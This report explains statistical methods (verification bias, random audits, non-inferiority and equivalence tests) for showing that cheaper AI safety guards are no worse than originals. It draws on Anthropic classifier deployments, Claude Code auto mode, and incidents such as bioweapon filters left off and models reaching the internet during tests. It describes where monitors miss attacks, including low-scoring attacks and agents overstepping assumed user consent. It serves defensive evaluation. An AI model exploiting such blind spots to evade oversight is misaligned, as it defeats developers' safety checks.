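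In September, OpenAI said it would let outside groups test models during training as well as before launch, but it named no partners and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). In November, it signed agreements with four groups. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of Altman's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

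## Evidence from live traffic

A developer who runs a cheaper guard on real traffic can collect more data in a day than most laboratory tests produce in total. The data measure the guard's cost and false alarms well but its misses poorly, because the harmful requests it lets through sit unflagged in the logs among millions of harmless ones.

### A month of traffic at Anthropic

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic tried its probe-led system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a classifier scores real exchanges without blocking any. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage and that the whole system flagged 0.05%. Fewer than 1% of the exchanges that reached the second stage were therefore flagged.

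Most of the reduction in computation comes from running the second-stage classifier on only 5.5% of traffic. If the earlier system used 100 units of computation, the newer second-stage classifier would use about 50 on all traffic. On 5.5% of traffic it would use about 2.75, close to the 3.5 that Anthropic reports for the whole system.

Even if every flag was a mistake, a 0.05% flag rate means the system stopped only about one harmless exchange in 2,000. The paper compares this with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025, but Anthropic's newer version of that older design refused only 0.073% of live traffic. The exchange classifier refused 0.038% and the two-stage cascade 0.036%, so the system that uses the least compute flagged roughly a third more traffic than the two before it. These rates come from different periods, when users may have been asking for different things.

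None of these figures measures how many attacks got through. Suppose that in every 100,000 exchanges, one is harmful and the system wrongly flags 49 harmless ones. It would flag 0.050% of traffic if it caught every attack and 0.049% if it caught none. A fall in the flag rate could mean either fewer false alarms or more missed attacks.

Kramár and colleagues likewise used ordinary user prompts at Google only to count false alarms, and measured misses on their separate collections of attacks.

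### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It occurs when the result of a cheap test determines who gets the definitive one, and it makes the cheap test look better at finding disease than it is. For example, doctors usually recommend a prostate biopsy only to men whose blood test is above a certain threshold, so they learn little about cancer in men below it.

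*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer and some then have a biopsy.

| Scan result | People scanned | People biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

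Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans had a biopsy. If the other nine-tenths have cancer at the same rate, there are about 50 cancers among all the people with normal scans, and the scan caught only 67 of 117, or 57%.

This correction requires biopsies from some people with normal scans. It also assumes that, among people with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy were chosen at random. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", and newer methods, such as those proposed in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025), still depend on it.

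If nobody checks the exchanges that the first stage of a cascade dismisses as harmless, the number of missed attacks among them could be anything from zero upwards. Collecting traffic for longer doesn't narrow that range.

A handful of checks helps only a little. In the scan example, finding one missed cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsies would raise the corrected detection rate from 77% to 87%. An estimate that depends this much on one patient is not much use for comparing two guards.

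### How large a random audit has to be

The direct remedy is to run the original version, or another costly check, on a random sample of traffic, including exchanges that the cheaper guard passed. The expected number of missed attacks in the sample is:

expected misses = N × h × m

Here N is the number of exchanges in the sample, h is the share that are harmful and m is the cheaper guard's miss rate. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful and the guard misses 20% of those, one exchange in 500,000 is a missed attack. A sample of about 500,000 exchanges would contain one missed attack on average, but about 37% of samples that size would contain none. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the sample needs about 1.5 million exchanges.

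Estimating the miss rate takes a larger sample. A sample of 5 million exchanges would contain about 50 attacks, of which the guard would miss about 10. Even if the audit found all 50 attacks, the 95% interval for the miss rate would run from about 10% to 34%.

Running the original on 1% of traffic adds only 1% of the computation it used when it ran on everything, which is manageable, but somebody also has to read what it flags. At the exchange classifier's rate of 0.038%, a sample of 500,000 exchanges would produce about 190 flags, perhaps one of which would be a real attack that the cheaper guard missed.

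An audit that uses the original version can't find attacks that fool both versions. It may also overstate how well the original would perform in use, because attackers have been adjusting their prompts to get past the cheaper guard that is currently deployed, not the original.

### Sampling near the threshold

Developers can find missed attacks faster by checking more of the exchanges that scored just below the threshold. Suppose a guard handles 10 million exchanges and misses 20 attacks, of which 16 are in the highest-scoring 1% of the exchanges it passed. Checking that 1%, about 100,000 exchanges, would find one missed attack per 6,250 checks, compared with about one per 500,000 when checking at random.

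The other four are spread over 9.9 million low-scoring exchanges. If the developer checks one in 1,000 of these, the audit will almost certainly find none of the four. If it does find one, that miss has to count as 1,000, because each checked exchange represents 1,000 exchanges, and the estimate of total misses would jump from 16 to 1,016. A skilled attacker tries to get a low score, so the most worrying misses are in the traffic this method checks least.

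Cronin and Vickers simulated 5,000 patients and a test with a true AUC of 0.750, then checked only some of the patients with the definitive test. When they checked 10% of patients, spread fairly evenly over the range of scores, 95% of the corrected AUC estimates fell between 0.677 and 0.820. When they checked 60% but almost nobody in the lowest-scoring three-tenths, the range widened to between 0.552 and 0.819. The estimates were worse despite six times as many checks because so few of the checks were of low scorers. A developer should therefore keep a random sample of low-scoring traffic alongside the targeted sample.

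### Claude Code's automatic approvals

Few developers are known to have compared a cheaper safeguard with a more expensive one in live use. The most detailed comparison concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which originally asked users to approve commands before it ran them. Reviewing these requests took a lot of attention, and users approved 97% of them. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Its first stage quickly answers yes or no, and its second stage reasons about whatever the first one flags.

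Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports how the first stage did alone and with the second added:

| Version | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real dangerous actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The cheap stage alone caught more dangerous actions than the two stages together. The expensive stage cleared most of the false alarms, which made the system tolerable to use, but it also cleared some dangerous actions. Testing only on the 10,000 real actions would have shown the drop in false alarms but not the drop in dangerous actions caught.

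The data also give a more precise estimate of the false alarm rate than of the miss rate. The false alarm rate is probably between 0.3% and 0.5%, while the miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic had only 52 dangerous actions because Claude had to attempt each one in a real session, and then an employee had to refuse it or someone had to flag it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

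Anthropic later compared the classifier with human approval. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

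This is strong evidence that the classifier does better than a tired person clicking through requests, although the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. It is weaker evidence of how well the classifier handles ambiguous commands. In most of the earlier misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

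Anthropic also compared the two methods in real sessions, but verification bias is again a problem because the comparison covers only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Among these, 6.3% of manual approval sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. The comparison doesn't account for how often each kind of session gets flagged. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the rates across all sessions would be 0.063% and 0.072%, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Both sets of rates exclude harmful sessions that the systems failed to flag.

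### What inserted test cases can measure

Inserting known attacks into live traffic helps because real ones are rare. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a developer would have to search 30 million exchanges to find 300 real attacks. The developer can instead insert 300 known attacks in an afternoon and count how many the guard misses.

Apollo Research similarly tested auto mode by adding synthetic attacks to records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks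 to find weaknesses. The real rate could also be higher than 7%, since the inserted cases cover only attacks that somebody has thought of.

Known test cases can also reveal that a guard isn't running. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for everyone on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received any flags, just as if there had been no attacks. Sending one known harmful prompt through the platform each day would have exposed the gap almost immediately.

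In this case somebody had accidentally switched off a safeguard, not replaced it with a cheaper one, but a replacement can fail in the same way if a developer connects it to only some routes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that software bugs created effective jailbreaks during development and red-teaming, and recommends testing the whole system end to end. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), suspects that people who get past such classifiers may often have found a way around them instead of a jailbreak.

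### Late discoveries and model updates

Storing traffic lets a developer search later for misuse it missed, using a better classifier. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors wrote during the eleven months, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

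Those 62 amount to about one in every 2 million exchanges. If real attacks were that rare on a public service, and a guard missed 20% of them, an auditor would have to check about 11 million random exchanges, on average, to find one missed attack. Contractors may behave differently from the public, and reading flagged transcripts can't show what the scan missed.

Anthropic already has some of the means for regular checks of this kind. Its 2025 safeguards plan pairs real-time classifiers with more powerful "offline classifiers" that look for jailbreaks afterwards. If Anthropic also ran the offline classifiers on a random sample of unflagged traffic, the results could fill in the missing row in the verification table.

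Outside reports can reveal failures that no classifier was built to detect. In April 2026, a tip led Anthropic to contractors who had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. The flaw had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. But reports are a poor way to count misses, because a user will probably complain if an agent deletes their database but has every reason to keep quiet after obtaining advice on weapons.

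Incidents can also take months to discover. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for security tests in which Claude had reached the open internet by mistake. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not discover it until August. A clean record in a cheaper guard's first few weeks is therefore weak evidence that it works.

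By the time a developer has collected enough evidence, the model or the guard may have changed. One of Shire and Kim's probes lost half its detection rate after a model update, so a developer can't assume that old results still hold. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, OpenAI replayed recent user conversations, with identifying details removed, through the new model. A developer could do the same with a guard and see right away whether its flag rate had changed. But attacks are as rare in replayed traffic as in live traffic, so the developer would still need to add known attacks to find out whether the guard had begun to miss more of them.

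## How to show that a cheaper version is no worse

A cheaper guard can match the original's score and still fail on different prompts. To show that it is no worse, a developer has to compare the two versions prompt by prompt and rule out any loss larger than a limit set before the test. Medical researchers have the same problem when they test a cheaper or gentler treatment against an established one, and AI researchers have begun to use their methods.

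### Gains and losses that cancel

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared language models with compressed copies. Across six kinds of quantisation and seven question-answering tests, accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points. But up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, and the team calls these changes flips.

Gains and losses can balance on a four-option test, even though a wrong answer can change to another wrong one, because compression changes wrong answers more often than right ones. Dutta and colleagues found that models tend to score their wrong answers only slightly above the alternatives, so the small errors that compression adds are more likely to change them. In one 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. When a guard gives yes-or-no labels,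 every wrong label that changes becomes right and offsets a right label that became wrong.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) found the same pattern in public records of 1,707 comparisons between an original model and a compressed one. Discordance is the share of test items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Median discordance was 12.0%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. On one test of 198 questions, the compressed model lost 34 right answers and gained 34 others. Newer compression methods had lower discordance, with a median of 4.8% in one company's tests of its own releases.

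Singh also audited 17 claims, from research papers, model cards and vendors' documents, that a compressed model is as good as its original. Sixteen met the audit's rules. Nobody making these 16 claims stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible, or released item-by-item results for the tests behind them. Without those results, outsiders can't count the flips. The claims may still be true. Singh could not assess five of them numerically, but ten of the other eleven were based on enough test items to support a margin of 2 points, by Singh's formula.

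These comparisons and claims concern general benchmarks, such as exam questions and school mathematics, rather than safety tests, and safety can change separately. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 compressed versions of six models with the originals or their least compressed versions. In nine of the 45, a measure of text quality changed by less than 2 points, while the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by between 12 and 68 points. Seven of these nine used one of two popular 4-bit methods. Milder compression, to about five bits or more, changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points.

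Averaging over models can hide changes too. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), 4-bit compression raised the average refusal rate on harmless prompts only from 18.6% to 19.1%, but one model's rate rose by 22.4 percentage points and another's fell by 15.2.

A developer should report new catches and new misses separately, because an attacker can exploit the misses and ignore the catches. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) does something close to this by tracking which prompts change from refusal to compliance.

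Some flips would happen even if the model didn't change. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to one Llama model under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, and the model's decision changed at least once on 32% of them. A developer should therefore first compare the original model with itself to learn how many flips to expect from chance. Ordinary questions can serve as another control. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026), a change in how the server batched requests flipped 0.51% of safety results but only 0.14% of results on ordinary questions.

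### Finding no difference is not enough

Developers often report that the difference between two versions was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the versions are alike, because a small or noisy test rarely detects a difference even when one exists.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the cheaper version. The developer first fixes a non-inferiority margin, m, which is the largest loss of protection that would still count as "no worse". The cheaper version passes only if the data rule out a larger loss:

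observed loss + 1.645 × standard error < m

With a critical value of 1.645, a version whose true loss equals the margin has at most a 5% chance of passing. An equivalence test also rules out a gain larger than the margin, which matters when a change in either direction would be a problem.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) calculates how much the choice of release rule matters. In its example, an updated model's true score is 0.20 lower than the original's, the margin is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A developer who blocks the update only on detecting a loss beyond the margin would release it 56% of the time. With a non-inferiority test, the developer would release it less than 0.1% of the time.

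They also simulated an update that got worse in one of 32 categories. The first rule allowed its release in 99.7% of trials, while a non-inferiority test allowed it in 2.6%. The loss in that category was only a tenth larger than the allowed margin, so the first rule would let a serious loss through less often than 99.7% of the time.

### How many prompts a test needs

Give both versions the same n prompts. On each prompt, the cheaper version loses one point, gains one point or matches the original. If the two versions are equally good overall, the variance of this difference is simply the discordance, d, so the standard error of the average is √(d/n). The number of prompts needed is:

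n = ((z_α + z_β) × √d / m)²

Here z_α is 1.645 for a 5% chance of wrongly passing a version whose loss equals the margin, and z_β is 0.842 for an 80% chance of passing a version that is truly as good.

If two guards have a discordance of 3% and the margin is half a percentage point, the formula gives (2.486 × √0.03 / 0.005)², or about 7,420 harmful prompts. The guards would differ on about 223 of them. The cheaper guard would pass if it missed 117 of these that the other guard caught and caught the 106 that the other missed, but it would fail with a split of 118 to 105.

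| Discordance | Margin of 2 points | 1 point | 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 155 | 619 | 2,474 |
| 3% | 464 | 1,855 | 7,420 |
| 12% | 1,855 | 7,420 | 29,677 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. Using different prompts for each guard also makes the test much larger. If both guards catch 95% of attacks, each needs about 23,500 prompts of its own, instead of the 7,420 they could share.

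The formula assumes that the cheaper version is exactly as good as the original. If it is a quarter of a point worse, which is within the margin, the test needs about 29,700 prompts to have the same chance of passing it. Singh uses the same formula for two-sided equivalence tests, but the chance of passing those is only about 60%, because the result can fail on either side.

The prompts must also be independent, so 7,420 variations on 300 harmful requests would not be enough. Both versions must be scored the same way. In one of Singh's tests, changing only the rule for extracting a model's final answer raised its mathematics score from 23.2% to 56.6%.

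### Equivalence tests on safety benchmarks

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, applied an equivalence test to safety scores. Scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model in extra steps, aren't usually meant to save money, but the statistical problem is the same. Before collecting data, Gringras registered a margin of 2 points in either direction, then scored 60,112 answers from six leading models on four benchmarks covering bias, truthfulness, flattery and refusals.

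One scaffold had the model reason in steps with simple tools, and another had a second copy of the model criticise its answer. Each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Both losses were statistically significant, but both scaffolds passed because the data ruled out losses larger than about 1.4 points, which was small enough to accept.

The third scaffold split each question into parts for separate copies of the model to answer. It failed, lowering the average score by 7.3 points. Some of that loss may come from the test itself. The splitting step usually dropped the multiple-choice options, and Gringras found that question format alone could change scores by 5 to 20 points.

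The detailed results were much less reassuring than the two passes. Only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark passed on their own, although smaller samples make a pass harder. The third scaffold changed the average flattery score by just 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse with it and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better, so the average is no use to a company that uses Opus.

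### The full procedure

A fixed set of prompts leaves out attackers who adapt, and an average over the set can hide a failure on one kind of input. A fuller comparison has these steps:

1. Keep the first thoroughly tested version of the safety measure in working order, along with the model it protected.
2. List the attack types and input conditions that the measure should cover, such as long prompts or other languages, and fix a margin for each.
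3. Choose among the cheaper candidates on one set of prompts, and save an unpublished set for the final test.
4. Set both versions to the same false alarm rate.
5. Run both versions and a deliberately weakened one on the final set, with the same scoring. Require the cheaper version to pass in every condition.
6. Have new attackers spend equal effort on both versions, and compare the time to first success.
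7. If the cheaper version fails in any condition, or there is too little data to tell, keep the original for that kind of input.
8. After switching, audit a random sample of live traffic, and repeat the test whenever the guard or the main model changes.

Between full tests, a developer can regularly run a small but strong attack, much as Wong and colleagues checked one batch of images with PGD after each training epoch.

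### Passing in every condition

Each condition needs its own margin because a cheaper guard can do well in one and fail in another. Google DeepMind's attention probe, for example, failed on long prompts.

Zhang, Wu and Qian show that a developer who requires a pass in every condition can test each one at the usual 5% level, without making the tests stricter as the number of conditions grows. The developer would release an unsafe version only if that version wrongly passed the test in a condition where it is unsafe, which happens at most 5% of the time.

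The disadvantage is that good versions fail more often. If a cheaper guard is as good as the original and has an 80% chance of passing in each of ten independent conditions, it passes all ten only 11% of the time. Restoring an 80% chance overall takes about 2.2 times as many prompts per condition. With 3% discordance and half-point margins, that is about 16,000 prompts per condition, or 160,000 in all. With 2-point margins, it is about 10,000 in all. A developer may therefore have to use the narrow margins only for the most dangerous kinds of request.

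Too little test data can block every update. When Zhang, Wu and Qian tried their method on small digit classifiers, they had only 35 to 37 test images per class. All five attempts kept the original model. A second round did too, even though further training had raised average accuracy.

If a developer uses the same prompts to choose a cheaper version and to test it, the test becomes too easy to pass. In another simulation, Zhang, Wu and Qian tested 100 candidates that were all slightly too harmful and released any that passed. They released a candidate in 97.5% of trials, compared with 3.0% when they corrected for the number of candidates. If a version fails and the developer repairs it, the developer needs new prompts for the next test.

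Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured the same problem on real prediction tasks, some of them medical. When the rule was to accept any update that improved the validation score, 12.5% to 25.6% of accepted updates were no better on new data. Among gains of half a point or less, the share was 38% to 64%. Sunaryono's method chooses each update on one part of the data, judges it on another, and requires a minimum gain. This reduced the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less.

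### Matching false alarms

Checking the threshold requires a large test of its own. Suppose a developer wants both guards to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts and tests each on 10,000 of them. If each guard flags ten, its true rate could still be from 0.05% to 0.18%, so one guard could raise three times as many false alarms as the other. With a million harmless prompts, the uncertainty shrinks to about 6% of the rate in either direction. Ordinary traffic supplies plenty of harmless prompts, so this part of the test is fairly easy to run.

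A chat model trained to refuse has no threshold to adjust, so the developer can add a condition that the cheaper version must not refuse harmless prompts more often than the original by more than a set margin.

### Equal effort from attackers

Time to first success is a better measure than the number of successful prompts, because one good attack can produce thousands of them. Attempts that fail are still useful data, since 40 hours without success shows that the guard withstood that attacker for at least 40 hours.

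Attackers who have spent months on the original know its weak points and would probably break it sooner than a new design. That would make the cheaper version look safer than it is. The developer can avoid this by recruiting new attackers, pairing them by skill and randomly assigning one of each pair to each version. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends a similar design for experiments on computer systems. Afterwards, the developer should also try every successful attack on the other version, because an attack that works only on the cheaper one is direct evidence of a new weakness.

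A standard formula from medical survival analysis gives the number of successes needed. If R is the largest acceptable ratio between the rates at which attackers break the two versions, the total is:

successes = 4 × (z_α + z_β)² / (ln R)²

A test would need about 52 successful attacks in total to rule out a doubling of the rate of successful attacks, or about 26 against each version if the two are equally strong. It would need about 10 in total to rule out a fivefold increase. Attackers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's probe-led classifiers and made one high-risk finding. At that rate, 26 findings would take about 45,000 hours for that system alone.

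For a strong guard, then, tests with human attackers can rule out only a large loss of protection. A developer can get more data by counting partial successes, such as a useful answer to one question out of eight, or by using automated attackers that run thousands of campaigns. But a cheaper guard could match the original on both measures and still be worse against a skilled person.

### Small losses that add up

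Suppose the margin is 2 points and a developer replaces a guard three times, losing 1 point of protection each time. With enough data, each new version passes when compared with the one before it. But the third replacement is 3 points worse than the original guard and would fail a direct comparison with it.

Medical researchers call this bio-creep. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates it with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the first. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated updates to medical software and found that bio-creep happened regularly under approval rules that did not control the error rate.

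*A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin partly on the first drug's trials against a placebo. A developer of safety measures can do better by testing every new version directly against the original. Zhang, Wu and Qian also suggest this, or setting a limit on total losses and counting each release's loss toward it.

The developer has to run the original again on current attacks rather than rely on its old scores. Drug trials often assume that the established treatment works as well now as it did in earlier trials. Julious (2011) calls this the constancy assumption in *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting*. It is a poor assumption for a guard, because people keep inventing attacks. Running the original again may become difficult if it was a probe and the company has retired the model whose activations it read.

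### Who sets the margin

A margin that sounds small can allow a large increase in successful attacks. A margin of half a percentage point allows 10% more if the original misses 5% of attacks, but 50% more if it misses 1%. Setting the margin as a share of the original's miss rate is therefore safer.

Drug regulators offer a model, and the FDA published its final guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, in 2016. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* says researchers should work out two margins and use the narrower. The first preserves part of the established treatment's effect, usually at least half. The second is the largest difference that doctors would accept.

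For a safety measure, the first margin alone would be far too loose. Anthropic's first Haiku guards raised the share of jailbreak attempts refused from 14% to about 95%, and a replacement that preserved half of this effect would refuse only about 55%. The second margin therefore has to mostly determine how much protection a replacement may lose, but setting it depends on judgement. According to Pink Sheet's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, drug companies complained that the FDA's definition of this margin was vague and subjective, but the FDA kept it.

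The metric also has to reflect the harm. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes a non-inferiority test for two classifiers that detect misaligned AI interactions, with an AUC margin of 0.05. Shire and Kim's probe would have passed easily because its AUC barely changed after a model update, even though its detection rate fell by half.

Researchers also sometimes choose wide margins to avoid the expense of large trials, because doubling the margin cuts the number of prompts needed to a quarter. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of decision models, openly bases its 2-point margin on the smallest difference that its 2,000 test items could detect, not on how harmful errors would be. That is reasonable for a research comparison but a poor way to decide how many extra attacks are acceptable.

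Picking the margin after seeing the results is worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out that a limit calculated from the data shows only which effects the test has ruled out, and doesn't establish that two versions are equivalent.

A company that saves money on a guard doesn't bear most of the harm if the guard fails. This is a good reason for an outsider, such as a regulator or an independent evaluator, to set the margin or at least approve it. If no outsider can, the company can publish the margin before the test so that others can object.

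### Whether the test is worth its cost

Running two guards on 7,420 prompts costs very little, but writing new prompts, checking their labels and paying skilled attackers cost much more. Anthropic paid $95,000 through the bounty program for its early prototype, not counting staff time.

Suppose a full comparison costs $100,000, and the cheaper guard cuts the added cost of protection from 24% of the main model's running cost to 1%, roughly the percentages Anthropic gives for its first and latest guards. The comparison pays for itself once the developer has spent about $435,000 running the main model. A large company might spend that in a day or less. A small company that spends $20,000 a year would save $4,600 a year, too little to justify the comparison.

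A small developer can still use the original guard model for the most dangerous subjects and the cheaper one for everything else. Suppliers of guard models could also run the comparison once for all their customers and release the results for each test item. Each customer would then need to test only what differs in its own use, such as its languages or its main model.

### When the original is not good enough

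Showing that a cheaper version matches the original proves little if the original works poorly. The distilled copies of Llama Guard 3, for example, matched a mediocre teacher. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* points out that such a comparison is useful only if good evidence already supports the established treatment.

A poor test causes a similar problem. If the prompts are so easy that any guard catches them, or so hard that none does, the two versions will look the same even if one is worse. Medical researchers say a trial has assay sensitivity if it can tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. *Through the looking glass* explains that a non-inferiority trial can succeed because it lacks assay sensitivity, and that European regulators recommend adding a placebo group where possible. This is often impossible because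 doctors can't ethically withhold a lifesaving treatment.

AI developers rarely have that difficulty, since they can run an unprotected model or a deliberately weakened guard in a closed test. If the test also rates the weakened guard "no worse" than the original, it is too insensitive to support any conclusion about the cheaper version.

The cheaper version should also meet an absolute limit on its miss rate, whatever the original's rate is. For rare failures, the 3/n rule gives how many prompts are needed to test this.

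Comparing with the original can also be too strict. DeepMind's rolling-window probe beat the Gemini guard on known jailbreaks but not on rewritten attacks. It would fail a test that required a pass in every condition, although some developers might reasonably prefer it. They could run both guards on the kinds of input where the probe is weaker, or accept the loss and disclose which attacks the probe handles worse.
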